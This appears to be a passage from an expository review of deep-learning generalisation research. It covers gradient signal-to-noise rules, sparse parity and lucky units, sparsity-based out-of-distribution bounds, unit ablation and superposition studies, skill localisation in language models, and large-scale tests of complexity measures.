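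Unlike flatness, the ratio stays the same when a hidden unit's weights are rescaled, because each mean gradient and its standard deviation change by the same factor. But it does change when parameters are combined, so it depends on what counts as a part of the network. Suppose half the examples give two parameters the gradients 0.3 and −0.1, and the other half give them −0.1 and 0.3. Each parameter then has a mean of 0.1, a variance of 0.04 and a ratio of 0.25. The two gradients add up to 0.2 for every example, so there is no noise along the direction that moves both parameters together. There is only noise along the direction that moves them apart. In this case, what generalises is a direction involving both parameters, which a list of single parameters would miss.

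### Error that never reaches test predictions

In *A Theory of Generalization in Deep Learning*, Litman and Guo (2026) track a network's outputs throughout training. At any moment, the network's errors on the training examples form a pattern across the training set. This pattern can affect test predictions only by changing the parameters. If a pattern never changes them during training, it affects neither the training outputs nor the test outputs.

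Let $J_S$ hold the derivative of every training output with respect to every parameter, and let $J_Q$ hold the same for a test set. Under gradient descent with very small steps, the training outputs move according to $J_S J_S^\top$ and the test outputs according to $J_Q J_S^\top$. Both products end in $J_S^\top$, so any pattern that $J_S^\top$ sends to zero disappears from both. The patterns sent to zero throughout training form what Litman and Guo call the reservoir, and those through which training lowers the loss form what they call the signal channel. The result holds for every test set, even if the network's features move far from their starting point.

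The exact version of the theory has limited scope because the reservoir holds only error that training never removes. A network that fits every random label exactly under squared loss has no error left, so none of the noise it memorised could have been in the reservoir. In the theory's approximate version, a direction that lowers the training loss only slightly can change test predictions only by a limited amount, and the tightness of that limit depends on the test set.

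The speed at which training removes error in each direction also matters. If $J_S$ stays constant, training for a time $t$ removes a share $1 - e^{-t\sigma_j^2/n}$ of the error in direction $j$, where $\sigma_j$ is the direction's singular value in $J_S$. If $\sigma_j^2/n$ is 1 in one direction and 0.001 in another, then by $t = 5$ training has removed 99.3 per cent of the error in the first and 0.5 per cent in the second. Removing 99.3 per cent in the second takes until $t = 5{,}000$. Litman and Guo use this to explain grokking, a sudden rise in test accuracy long after training accuracy has become perfect. In their account, the fast directions are enough to fit the training examples, but the network has to learn the slow ones to get the general rule.

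### Steady signal and wandering noise

Memorised noise passes through the signal channel, so the theory needs another explanation for why it does so little harm. Litman and Guo attribute this to training on small random batches. Steps point the same way and add up where examples agree, but point in random directions and mostly cancel where they disagree. After 10,000 equal steps, a steady drift ends 10,000 step lengths from its start, while a random walk typically ends about 100 away.

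Noise isn't purely random, though, because training returns to the same examples again and again. Any accidental tilt in the training set pushes the same way on each pass. Their bound on how far noise can move test predictions includes this effect:

$$O\!\left(\frac{T}{\sqrt n} + \sqrt{\frac{\eta T}{b}}\right)$$

$T$ is the total training time, $\eta$ the learning rate and $b$ the batch size. Genuine signal moves predictions in proportion to $T$. The first term also grows with $T$, but with 10,000 examples it is a hundred times smaller than the effect of the signal, ignoring constants.

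The bound requires that replacing two training examples changes the gradients in noisy directions by only order $1/n$. A network that memorises seems unlikely to satisfy this, because its gradient on a memorised example is close to zero but would be large if the example had not been in the training set. The proof is therefore least secure for networks that memorise, whose ability to generalise is hardest to explain.

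### A rule for which parameters to update

From the same theory, Litman and Guo derive a test that training can apply to each parameter at each step. Leave one example out of a batch, update the parameter using the others, and see whether the loss on the omitted example falls. For a small step, it falls if the omitted example's gradient has the same sign as the average of the others. Averaging over the choice of omitted example gives the mean product of the gradients of two different examples:

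$$\frac{1}{b(b-1)}\sum_{a \ne c} g_{a,k}\,g_{c,k} = \mu_k^2 - \frac{\sigma_k^2}{b-1}$$

Here $g_{a,k}$ is the gradient of example $a$ for parameter $k$, and $\mu_k$ and $\sigma_k^2$ are the mean and variance of these gradients within the batch. The rule updates parameter $k$ only when the right-hand side is positive, that is, when $\mu_k^2 > \sigma_k^2/(b-1)$.

If the variance is 0.04 and the batch has 32 examples, the threshold is 0.04/31, or about 0.0013. A parameter with a mean gradient of 0.2 passes, because the square of the mean is 0.04, while one with a mean of 0.01 has a square of 0.0001 and fails. Dividing by the variance gives signal-to-noise ratios of 1 and 0.0025, with a cut-off of 1/31, or about 0.032.

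The cut-off depends on the batch size, so the same parameter can fail at one batch size and pass at another. With 1,024 examples per batch and the same mean and variance, the threshold falls to about 0.00004 and the second parameter also passes. The test is lenient because it requires only that the mean exceed one standard error. If gradients are roughly normally distributed, a parameter with no signal will pass on about a third of batches of 32. The working version of the method uses running averages over recent batches, which makes these false passes rarer, and it reduces updates gradually near the threshold.

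Litman and Guo also derive a version of the rule that selects directions instead of single parameters. In the earlier two-parameter example, the simple rule would update both parameters. The full version would keep the direction that moves them together and drop the one that moves them apart.

They added the per-parameter rule to AdamW, a standard training method that adjusts the step size for each parameter, and compared it with ordinary AdamW:

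| Task | Measure | AdamW | With the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Division modulo 97, small transformer, 25% of cases for training | Steps to 95% held-out accuracy | 29,450 | 5,950 |
| Solving a transport equation from noisy starting data | Iterations to a relative error of 0.40 | 3,300 | 1,400 |
| The same equation | Lowest relative error | 0.309 | 0.249 |
| Fine-tuning a language model on preferences, 30% of them reversed | Final accuracy on clean preferences | 0.566 | 0.641 |
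| The same language model | Average drift from the original model | 0.41 | 0.14 |

For the equation, the AdamW column gives the best result from four learning rates, so overall step size alone doesn't explain the advantage. The language model was Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, with about half a billion parameters. The equation and language-model results come from three random seeds each. In two further experiments, on a chaotic system and on noisy images, ordinary training improved at first and then got worse as it fitted the noise, while training with the rule kept its gains.

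These experiments change which parameters are updated during training and then measure performance on new data, so they are better causal evidence than the correlations of Liu and colleagues. They support the claim that filtering out poorly supported updates improves generalisation, but they don't show that a fixed set of parameters is responsible, since a parameter's update can be filtered out at one step and kept at the next.

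Litman and Guo's theory also relies on complexity to separate useful structure from memorisation. Both lower the training loss, so both lie in the signal channel. To rank the directions within that channel, Litman and Guo introduce a complexity measure on the outputs and prefer directions that reduce the loss most per unit of complexity. The line between useful structure and memorisation therefore depends on the measure they choose.

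### Visible changes can be wrong

A direction that reaches test predictions can still make them worse. Amir (2026), in *On Grokking and the Dynamics of Generalization*, extends the theory of Litman and Guo and works out when such a change lowers the error. For squared loss, if $e$ is the current error on the evaluation data and $d$ is the change in the predictions, the squared error changes by

$$\|e + d\|^2 - \|e\|^2 = 2\langle e, d\rangle + \|d\|^2$$

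If the right answer is 1 and the network predicts 0, moving the prediction to 0.5 reduces the error. Moving it to −0.5 changes the prediction by the same amount but increases the error, and overshooting to 2.5 also increases it.

Whether the change helps also depends on the evaluation data. Amir gives conditions under which the same training run generalises on one distribution but not on another, and shows that measurements of training alone can't, in general, determine whether or when a network will generalise. This limits what any gradient statistic from the training set can show about unusual inputs. Amir also constructs training runs in which test accuracy jumps after an arbitrarily long delay even though the features never change, so a late jump alone is not evidence that a new circuit has formed.

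*Domain Generalization Guided by Gradient Signal to Noise Ratio of Parameters* (Michalkiewicz, Faraki and colleagues, 2023) uses the signal-to-noise ratio the other way round to help image networks generalise to unfamiliar image sources. During training, the method temporarily mutes the parameters with the highest ratios. The researchers trained on three sources of images, tested on a fourth, and report improvements over existing methods. They reason that the most predictive parameters may rely on features specific to the training sources, and that muting them forces the network to learn other features.

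This doesn't contradict Litman and Guo's results, because muting a part during a training step is different from withholding updates to it, and the test data come from a different source. But it means that a high ratio doesn't reliably identify the parts that generalise once the distribution changes.

### Lucky units

A different argument, based on a task called sparse parity, concerns hidden units and their random initial weights. *Pareto Frontiers in Neural Feature Learning* (Edelman, Goel and colleagues, 2023) describes the task using a light bulb and $n$ switches. Only $k$ of the switches matter, and flipping any one of those always changes whether the bulb is on. The learner receives random settings of all the switches, with the bulb's state for each setting, and must identify the $k$ that matter.

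The task is hard because partial knowledge does not help. Someone who knows all but one of the relevant switches can still predict the bulb no better than chance. Even so, 25 random examples are probably enough to identify the relevant switches. If 3 of 50 switches matter, there are 19,600 possible sets, and each example rules out about half of the remaining wrong ones. A computer could find the right set by trying them all, but gradient descent has to follow small slopes, most of which contain almost no information about the answer.

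Edelman and colleagues prove a lower bound that combines four resources. If

$$\frac{r\,T}{\tau^2\,\delta} \le \frac{1}{2}\binom{n}{k}$$

then for at least one choice of relevant switches, training will with probability at least $1-\delta$ proceed as if it had never seen the labels. Here $r$ is the number of parameters, $T$ the number of training steps and $\tau$ the precision of the gradients, which takes roughly $1/\tau^2$ examples to achieve. The bound allows for worst-case errors of that size in the gradients. A learner can escape it with a larger network, more data, longer training or more luck, and plenty of one can make up for a shortage of another.

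A wider network helps because it has more chances of containing a well-placed unit. Suppose each hidden unit starts with connections to 10 randomly chosen switches out of 50. The chance that these include all 3 relevant ones is

$$\frac{10 \times 9 \times 8}{50 \times 49 \times 48} \approx 0.0061$$

or about 1 in 163. A network with 10 hidden units has a 6 per cent chance of containing at least one such unit. With 100 units the chance is 46 per cent, and with 1,000 it is 99.8 per cent. A lucky unit has fewer irrelevant switches to tell apart from the relevant ones, so the relevant ones stand out in its gradient after fewer examples. Edelman and colleagues call these units "lottery tickets", a term from earlier work on small subnetworks that train well on their own.

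Their theorem shows that if each unit starts with $s$ connections, where $s$ is sufficiently large compared with $k$, a two-layer network can identify the relevant switches with a width of order $(n/s)^k$ and a number of examples of order $n^2(s/k)^{k-1}$. The width has the same form as the odds in the example. Reducing $s$ from 50 to 10 in that example multiplies the required width by 125 and divides the required number of examples by 25, ignoring constants. If parameter count determined how much data a network needs, the larger network should need more.

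However wide it is, a network needs on the order of $n^k$ examples to learn parity if its hidden units stay close to their starting weights, as they do in some theories of very wide networks. Width also isn't always necessary. Barak and colleagues found in 2022, in work that Edelman and colleagues build on, that even a single unit gets a usable signal from its gradient when the supply of fresh examples is unlimited. The search for lucky units matters most when data are scarce.

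Edelman and colleagues tested this with two-layer networks, training 50 for each combination of width and dataset size. As predicted, wider networks succeeded on smaller datasets. They then tried wide networks with few initial connections on 16 real classification tasks with tabular data, where often only some columns matter. Increasing the width and starting with fewer connections each improved performance, and some of these networks did better than carefully tuned random forests, a strong method for such data.

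This argument gives individual units the clearest role of any in this section. The theory specifies what makes a unit useful before training starts, and changing the width or the initial connections changes the outcome as predicted. But a unit is lucky only for a particular task and a particular set of random starting weights, so training another copy would produce different lucky units. A network with 1,000 units in the example would have about six lucky ones, and removing one after training might make little difference. Parity is also an extreme case, since many real tasks reward partial progress. The difficulty in the lower bound comes from $\binom{n}{k}$, which is the number of functions the learner must choose between.

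### Functions that read few features

Aaronson, Lee and Li (2026), in *Sparsity and Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, explain how a learned function can work on data unlike its training set in terms of which input features it depends on. Their motivating example is a network trained to tell cats from dogs on images whose top-left pixel is always red, then given an image in which that pixel is yellow. Nobody expects this change to make the network call cats dogs, but standard learning theory doesn't rule it out.

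Let $x_1$ indicate whether the animal is a dog and $x_2$ whether the pixel is yellow. The true rule is $x_1$. The rule $x_1$ XOR $x_2$ gives the same answer when $x_2 = 0$ and the opposite answer when $x_2 = 1$. Both rules fit the training data perfectly because $x_2$ is always 0 there, but if $x_2$ is always 1 in the test data, the XOR rule is always wrong. A learner that prefers rules that use fewer features will choose $x_1$.

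The theorem of Aaronson and colleagues makes this precise. Suppose there are $n$ features and the truth depends on at most $k$ of them. Consider all the rules in some class that also read at most $k$ features. With probability at least $1-\delta$, every such rule that fits the training data perfectly has error at most $\epsilon$ if the number of examples is at least

$$m = C\,\frac{d + k\log n}{\epsilon}\,\log\frac{1}{\delta\epsilon}$$

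where $C$ is a constant and $d$ is the VC dimension of the class once the $k$ features are fixed. The guarantee covers the training distribution and every other distribution in which the features read by the rule or by the truth keep the same joint distribution. All the other features can change arbitrarily.

The proof uses the fact that whether the rule and the truth disagree on an input depends only on the features that at least one of them uses. If the joint distribution of those features stays the same, so does the probability of disagreement, which a standard bound already limits on the training distribution. The term $k\log n$ appears because the relevant features are not known in advance and there are at most $n^k$ ways to choose them.

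A rule that applies a threshold to a weighted sum of 5 features out of 1,000 has a VC dimension of $d = 6$ and a $k\log n$ of about 35, for a total of 41. If the rule could use all 1,000 features, the VC dimension alone would be 1,001.

The condition has to include the features that the learned rule uses, not just those that determine the correct label. With $k = 2$ the theorem also covers the XOR rule, but its guarantee for that rule doesn't hold when $x_2$ changes. The distribution of these features can change somewhat. If mistakes can be at most ten times as common in the new data as in the training data, about ten times as many training examples are enough, up to a logarithmic factor.

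To see whether sparsity helps in practice, Aaronson and colleagues predicted from census data whether a person earned more than 50,000 dollars a year. They trained on Californians and tested on Texans, using logistic regression, a simple model with one weight per feature, and a penalty that pushes weights to exactly zero. Varying the penalty changed how many of the 711 available features the model used. The accuracies below, in per cent, give equal weight to the two income groups and are averages over five random splits of the Californian data:

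| Features used | California, held-back people | Texas |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 82.5 | 81.7 |
| 102 | 87.5 | 86.8 |
| 311 | 87.7 | 86.5 |
| 604 | 87.7 | 85.4 |
| 672 | 87.7 | 82.9 |
| 702 | 87.6 | 77.3 |

From 102 features onwards, accuracy in California hardly changes, while accuracy in Texas falls by more than nine points. An ordinary test set would have shown almost no sign of this fall. It begins at about the point where the model starts using features whose distributions differ more between the two states, as one would expect from the theory.

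A weaker penalty also allows larger weights, so the number of features is not the whole explanation. At the two weakest settings the model used almost the same number of features, 701 and 702, but accuracy in Texas still fell from 79.0 to 77.3 per cent. Aaronson and colleagues describe the result as an association, and they didn't check the theorem's condition on the joint distribution.

The theorem concerns features of the input and doesn't identify any weight or hidden unit. Two networks can use the same five features through different circuits and have the same guarantee. The guarantee also depends on how the data are represented, since a rule that depends on one feature may depend on hundreds once the inputs are mixed together, as they usually are in a network's first layer.

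Aaronson and colleagues therefore prove a second version, for functions that depend on only $k$ directions in the input space. Searching over directions gives a much larger VC dimension than searching over features. For rules built from a fixed number of polynomial thresholds, it grows in proportion to $kn$ instead of $k\log n$. With 5 directions and 1,000 features, $kn$ is 5,000 and $k\log n$ is about 35. For other rules the VC dimension may be infinite, as in their example of a single fixed function applied along one direction that the learner can choose.

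The version for features still includes the capacity term $d$. This term is small for a threshold rule on five features, but it can grow with the number of parameters for a large network that takes the same five features as real-valued inputs. The guarantee is then as weak as the parameter-counting bounds it was meant to improve on. Using few features limits which changes in the data can worsen the learned function's performance, but the guarantee is still useful only if the function comes from a simple enough class.

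## The case that generalisation is spread across the network

In a wide network, the lucky units described in the previous section are replaceable. Supporters of the distributed view go further and expect a network that generalises well to depend little on any single part. Their best-known evidence comes from *On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization* (Morcos, Barrett and colleagues, 2018).

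### Switching off units one after another

Morcos and colleagues measured a network's accuracy as they silenced more and more of its units, a procedure called cumulative ablation. They set the outputs of randomly chosen units to zero, one after another, and measured accuracy after each until no units were left. When accuracy is plotted against the share of silenced units, the area under the curve is large if the network stays accurate with many units silenced.

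They tested a small fully connected network on MNIST, an 11-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10 and a 50-layer one on ImageNet, using ten random orders of ablation each time. In the convolutional networks, they silenced whole feature maps in the last three layers. For some of the networks, they randomised some or all of the training labels, as Zhang and colleagues had done. They measured accuracy on the training set because a network trained on random labels already performs at chance on the test set.

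Every network started near 100 per cent accuracy. Those trained on randomised labels lost accuracy after fewer ablations, although a larger share of random labels didn't always mean an earlier loss. In the MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks, adding random noise to all the units at once gave the same result, so the difference isn't limited to directions that line up with single units.

Random labels force a network to memorise, so this comparison doesn't show whether networks trained on real labels differ in the same way. To find out, Morcos and colleagues trained 200 networks with the same architecture on unmodified CIFAR-10, varying only the random starting weights, training data order and learning rate. The five networks that generalised best withstood ablation better than the five that generalised worst. The results for all 200 formed separate clusters rather than a smooth line, perhaps because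 training reached only a few kinds of solution.

In a separate experiment they trained 192 CIFAR-10 networks, two for each of 96 combinations of training settings such as learning rate and batch size. The rank correlation between the area under the ablation curve and test accuracy was 0.914, where 1 would mean that both put the networks in the same order. They then repeatedly drew 48 of the 96 settings and chose the one with the largest area, which can be measured without held-back data. The chosen setting had the best test accuracy of the 48 in 13 per cent of draws and was among the best five in 83 per cent. On average its test accuracy was about one percentage point below the best.

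This is strong evidence of prediction but not of causation, since the training settings might affect both robustness and generalisation.

### Why memorising should take more units

Morcos and colleagues explain the link through description length, the measure behind the compression bounds. A network that memorises should need a longer description than one that has found the pattern, so it should use more of its capacity and therefore more directions. If a memorising network uses 90 of its 100 units and a pattern-finding network uses only 10, silencing a random unit has a 90 per cent chance of damaging the first network and a 10 per cent chance of damaging the second.

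If this is right, complexity explains the ablation results, and the distributed and complexity views overlap. But Morcos and colleagues offer the argument as a rough intuition and didn't measure any description lengths.

The argument also undercuts the idea that computation in robust networks is spread across many units. In the example, the pattern-finding network is robust because 90 of its units are idle, and its output depends only on the other ten. Random ablation can't distinguish this from a network in which 100 units each contribute a little. *Robustness to Pruning Predicts Generalization in Deep Neural Networks* (2021) reports a related measure, the smallest fraction of parameters that a network can keep without its training loss rising. This fraction is highly informative about generalisation, and unlike a parameter count it correctly predicts that larger models generalise better.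 So networks that generalise well may need only a small fraction of their parameters, even if many different subsets would be enough.

A network can also become robust to ablation without generalising. A memorising network can cope with dropout during training by storing copies of the same information in several units. Morcos and colleagues trained MNIST networks with dropout rates of 10 to 30 per cent. Networks trained on random labels and those trained on real labels both withstood ablation up to the dropout rate used in training, but beyond that rate the random-label networks failed much sooner.

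### What average accuracy hides

Many researchers had studied units that respond mainly to one class, on the assumption that these units matter most. Morcos and colleagues tested this with a class selectivity index:

$$\text{selectivity} = \frac{\mu_{\max} - \mu_{\text{rest}}}{\mu_{\max} + \mu_{\text{rest}}}$$

Here $\mu_{\max}$ is the unit's average activity for the class that activates it most, and $\mu_{\text{rest}}$ is its average activity for all other classes. A unit that averages 3 for dogs and 1 for everything else scores 0.5. A unit that responds equally to every class scores 0, and one that responds to only one class scores 1.

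Morcos and colleagues found that a unit's selectivity barely predicted how much the test loss rose when they ablated it. The rank correlation was 0.095 on MNIST. On CIFAR-10 it was −0.428, so ablating more selective feature maps tended to raise the loss less, though nearly all of that correlation came from the early layers. Batch normalisation, which rescales the outputs of units during training, made networks more robust to ablation and their units less selective. The researchers concluded that highly selective units might even be harmful, and that studying them could mislead people about how networks work.

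Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, replied that average accuracy is the wrong measure. One of their networks sorts photographs into 365 kinds of place, and one of its units responds to beds. Ablating that unit lowered accuracy by 23 points on youth hostels and 15 points on bedrooms, but overall accuracy fell only from 50.6 to 50.4 per cent. A 23-point fall in one of 365 classes lowers the average by just 0.06 points.

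The bed unit was not unusual. For more than half of the units in the last convolutional layer, ablating that unit alone lowered accuracy on at least one class by over 10 points. A unit's selectivity predicted its largest effect on any class well, but predicted the drop in overall accuracy poorly. When Zhou and colleagues ablated the five units that mattered most to a class, accuracy on that class fell by about 28 points on average. When they ablated the top ten, it fell by more than 40. Ablating the same number of random units made almost no difference. Recognising a class therefore seems to depend on a modest group of units rather than on a single unit or the whole layer.

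The worst-hit of 365 classes will sometimes show a large loss by chance, so Zhou and colleagues ablated random directions, each a mixture of many units, as a baseline. Ablating single units caused larger losses in the worst-hit class than ablating random directions did, so the specialisation is real.

The two sets of results are compatible, because a unit can be vital for recognising bedrooms while barely affecting average accuracy across all classes. But Zhou and colleagues measured accuracy only on held-back images, so their results don't show whether the bed unit affects the generalisation gap or just the network's ability to recognise bedrooms in training and new images alike.

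### Changing selectivity during training

Ablation shows what a finished network relies on, which may differ from what it needed in order to learn. It can also miss a unit's role if other units duplicate that role. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity Considered Harmful*, therefore changed selectivity during training. They added the units' average selectivity to the training loss, multiplied by a constant that penalised or rewarded it, and trained 20 networks at each setting. ResNet18, ResNet20 and VGG16 are standard convolutional networks, and Tiny ImageNet is a reduced version of ImageNet.

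| Network and data | Reduction in average selectivity | Effect on test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, Tiny ImageNet | from 0.35 to 0.22 | rose from 51.57 to 53.60% |
| ResNet18, Tiny ImageNet | from 0.35 to 0.12 | no significant change |
| ResNet20, CIFAR-10 | 2.5-fold | no change |
| ResNet20, CIFAR-10 | about 20-fold | fell by about 2 points |
| VGG16, CIFAR-10 | 5-fold | fell by 0.5 points |
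| VGG16, CIFAR-10 | 10-fold | fell by about 1 point |

Rewarding selectivity did much more harm. In ResNet18, even the weakest reward tested lowered accuracy significantly, and a strong one reduced it to about 25 per cent.

A network could avoid the penalty by moving its class information from single units to combinations of units. To check for this, Leavitt and Morcos searched each layer for the combination with the highest selectivity. That maximum also fell as the penalty grew, so the networks had not simply shifted their selectivity to combinations. The exceptions were the last two convolutional layers, where the maximum stayed similar whatever the penalty. These layers are just before the output, where the network has to separate the classes.

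This is better evidence than ablation that networks don't need class-selective units, because it compares networks that learned with and without them. It doesn't refute Zhou and colleagues, whose networks developed such units and relied on them. Class selectivity is also a narrow property. A unit that detects fur has a clear function but scores low on the index because it responds to cats, dogs and bears.

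Selective units may also matter more at some stages of training than at others. *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) reports that selectivity in the early and middle layers rose during the first few epochs (passes through the data), then fell quickly. Ablating selective units during that period did much more damage than ablating them later. But Leavitt and Morcos's penalty on selectivity reduced accuracy only slightly, so networks can probably do without this stage.

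A second paper by Leavitt and Morcos, *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020), proposes a direct test of whether networks rely on single units or on combinations. Researchers would ablate units that respond to a feature such as curves, then ablate directions that represent curves across several units, and compare the damage. The random-direction baseline of Zhou and colleagues doesn't settle this, because a random direction is unlikely to represent anything in particular.

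### More features than units

There is good reason to expect features to lie along combinations of units. A layer with 1,000 units has room for only 1,000 directions at right angles to each other, but its inputs may have many more properties worth representing. A network can represent more features than it has units by giving them directions that overlap slightly, which is called superposition.

*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) demonstrates this with a tiny model trained to store five features in two dimensions and then recover them. When the features were present most of the time, the model kept the two most important ones and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80 per cent of the time, it stored four in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90 per cent, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon.

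The pentagon works because features are rarely present together. Adjacent directions are 72 degrees apart, so if only a neighbour of feature 1 is present, at strength 1, reading along feature 1's direction gives cos 72°, or about 0.31, when it should give 0. Subtracting 0.31 and setting negative results to zero removes the error. If both neighbours are present at strength 1, the reading is 0.62 and an error of 0.31 remains. But if each feature is present 10 per cent of the time, independently of the others, both neighbours are present only 1 per cent of the time.

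In such a model, each of the two units responds to at least four of the five features. Units that respond to several unrelated things are called polysemantic. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the example of a neuron in a language model that responds to city names, date formats, programming tokens and proper names, depending on the context.

High-dimensional spaces have room for many more nearly orthogonal directions. In a layer with 4,096 units, two random directions have an average squared overlap of 1/4,096. Removing one feature's direction therefore deletes that feature but takes away only about 0.02 per cent of the squared length of a typical other feature. Silencing one unit removes a little of every feature, typically about 0.02 per cent of its squared length, and deletes none. Ablating units one at a time could therefore make a network look undifferentiated even if each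 feature had a precise direction.

Under superposition, a feature can be spread across thousands of units and still be a single identifiable part, as long as that part is a direction. Some features do line up with single units. Elhage and colleagues attribute this to the step that sets negative outputs to zero, which acts on each unit separately and so favours features that match units. This would explain how one network can contain both a bed unit and many units with no clear meaning. Elhage and colleagues caution that it is very unclear how far their results from toy models apply to real networks.

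Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, provide evidence from larger models. A language model has to represent more than 50,000 tokens in at most a few thousand dimensions, and all four families of open models they examined showed strong superposition. They also used a toy model in which weight decay controlled the amount of superposition. At the same width, stronger superposition gave a lower loss, and the loss fell roughly in inverse proportion to the width. They drew fresh data at every training step, so these results concern how well a model can represent its inputs rather than the gap between training and test error.

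### How widely skills spread in language models

Whether a language model's skills are concentrated depends on how broadly one defines a skill. *Decodable But Not Detachable* (Armstrong, Ayoobi and Mukherjee, 2026) examined 939,008 neurons in three models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, and measured what share of each neuron's activity came from each of four academic subject areas. An even split would be 25 per cent each, and no neuron reached 60 per cent for any subject. A simple linear classifier could still identify the subject from the model's internal activity with more than 85 per cent accuracy, so the activity contained information about the subject even though no group of neurons specialised in it.

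For English, Spanish, Chinese and computer code, by contrast, between 0.65 and 1.14 per cent of neurons passed the 60 per cent mark. Silencing the 2 per cent of neurons most selective for one of these raised the loss on it by an average of 1.8 to 3.4 nats more than silencing random neurons did, and left the loss on the others almost unchanged. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that neurons specialise when training texts differ in their tokens, as Chinese and English do, but not when they share most of their vocabulary, as biology and physics do.

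Silencing the code neurons also lowered accuracy on school mathematics problems by 16 to 24 points compared with silencing random neurons. So neurons selected for one skill can also contribute to another.

Bair, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*, found stronger localisation when they selected attention heads by how much damage removing them causes rather than by how active they are. They silenced many random sets of heads and used regression to estimate each head's contribution. Qwen 2.5 7B has 784 heads, and removing the five with the largest estimated contribution to mathematics lowered its accuracy on school mathematics problems by 60.5 points but its average on general benchmarks by only one point.

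This is hard to reconcile with a strong version of the distributed view. But the heads were necessary, not sufficient, because a model that kept them and lost most of the others performed poorly. Bair and colleagues also conclude that larger models localise skills more strongly, though their mathematics results are mixed. The loss was 32 points for the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, 61 for the 7-billion one and 23 for the 14-billion one.

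*Discovering Decoupled Functional Modules in Large Language Models* (2026) looks for much larger groups. It sorts neurons into 10, 15 or 20 groups and finds ones for programming, mathematics and writing each time. With more groups, programming splits into narrower skills such as debugging, so the number of parts depends partly on how finely the researchers choose to divide the model.

Some language models also depend on a few neurons to work at all. Qin, Yu and colleagues (2025) tested 21 models in *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs* and could disable some of them by silencing only three neurons. When they asked a 70-billion-parameter model for the capital of France, it gave "Paris" a probability of 0.74 with one critical neuron silenced, 0.46 with two and 0.000005 with all three.

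A model can therefore generalise well and still fail if it loses a few particular neurons. Random ablation would almost never reveal them, because silencing a random 1 per cent of neurons hits all three only about once in a million tries. The curves of Morcos and colleagues describe typical units and give little information about the most important ones. But the whole model seems to need these neurons, so losing them would presumably ruin its performance on training text too. They are therefore unlikely to be what makes a model generalise rather than memorise.

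Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026), in *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, asked whether such critical parts are also good places to learn something new. Super weights are single parameters whose removal cripples a model. The researchers confirmed the effect in five models, but in five others, where they picked out the largest weights, removing them did nothing measurable. They then trained OLMo-1B, a model with 1.28 billion parameters, on multiple-choice science questions:

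| What they trained | Test accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing (original model) | 60.7% |
| The top 4,096 candidate super weights | 26.3% |
| 4,096 random weights in the same kind of layer | 64.2% |
| A low-rank update to whole attention layers | about 67% |

When Subramanian and colleagues trained only the candidate super weights, the training loss fell but performance on held-back data collapsed (guessing would get about 25 per cent), which suggests memorisation. So the weights that do the most damage when removed were the worst ones to train for generalisation. But training 4,096 random weights was enough to improve performance, so learning didn't have to involve most of the network.

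Bhandari, Chen and Gao (2025), in *Unraveling the cognitive patterns of Large Language Models through module communities*, found something similar at the level of modules. They identified groups of modules linked to particular skills in three Llama-family models and trained only those groups on matching tasks. This changed the weights more than training random groups of the same size did, but gave no clear advantage in accuracy. Training all the modules worked best, but it also adjusts far more parameters. The comparison with random groups is therefore better evidence that these skills are widely spread.

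## Do complexity measures predict which networks generalise?

Most papers that propose a complexity measure use only a few networks to test whether it predicts the generalisation gap. Larger tests began in 2019, and theorists have since worked out limits on how accurate any such measure can be.

### Ranking thousands of networks

Jiang and colleagues trained small convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 and varied seven settings: batch size, dropout rate, learning rate, depth, width, weight decay and optimiser (the algorithm that turns gradients into weight updates). Three options for each setting gave $3^7 = 2{,}187$ networks. They repeated the experiment five times and also ran it on SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers, training more than 10,000 networks in total.

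Each network was trained until its training loss reached about 0.01. If training had stopped after a fixed number of steps, some networks would have fitted the data more closely than others, and training loss alone could have predicted much of the difference in generalisation.

To score a measure, they used Kendall's rank correlation. For every pair of networks, it counts +1 if the network with the higher value of the measure also has the larger gap, and −1 if it has the smaller gap. The score is the average over all pairs:

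$$\tau = \frac{1}{N(N-1)}\sum_{i \ne j} \operatorname{sign}(\mu_i - \mu_j)\,\operatorname{sign}(g_i - g_j)$$

$N$ is the number of networks, $\mu_i$ is the measure's value for network $i$, and $g_i$ is that network's generalisation gap. A perfect ranking scores 1, a reversed one scores −1, and an unrelated measure scores about 0. If there are no ties, a score of 0.4 means that 70 per cent of the pairs of networks are in the right order.

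A measure can do well on this score just by tracking depth, which strongly affected the gap in these networks. A measure that reflected depth and was otherwise random would score 0.362. Jiang and colleagues therefore also calculated $\tau$ within groups of three networks that differed in only one setting, and averaged the results over all groups and all seven settings. The depth-only measure gets 0.11 on this second score.

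| Measure | All pairs | One setting at a time |
|---|---|---|
| Number of parameters | −0.175 | −0.154 |
| Spectral-norm bound | −0.537 | −0.434 |
| Distance of the weights from their starting values | −0.263 | −0.341 |
| Frobenius norm of the weights | 0.073 | 0.052 |
| Path norm | 0.373 | 0.311 |
| PAC-Bayes bound (random perturbations) | 0.293 | 0.360 |
| Sharpness bound (worst-case perturbations) | 0.400 | 0.398 |
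| Worst-case sharpness, scaled to each weight's size | 0.484 | 0.516 |
| Variance of the gradients at the end of training | 0.311 | 0.292 |
| For comparison: the true gap plus random noise | 0.714 | 0.487 |

The noise in the last row has a standard deviation of two percentage points. The path norm multiplies the squared weights along each path from an input to an output, adds up the products and takes the square root.

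The number of parameters predicted generalisation poorly, mainly because deeper networks had smaller generalisation gaps. It also describes only the architecture. Allerbo and Schön (2026) point out in *A Rigorous, Tractable Measure of Model Complexity* that a model's complexity only sets an upper limit on the complexity of the functions it produces. For example, a huge network with all its weights at zero computes a very simple function.

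That explanation doesn't apply to the spectral-norm bound, because its value depends on the trained weights. It ranked about 77 per cent of the pairs in the wrong order, and its correlation with the generalisation gap was negative for each of the seven settings. Part of the problem is that more dropout usually narrowed the gap but also made the norms larger, which should mean higher complexity.

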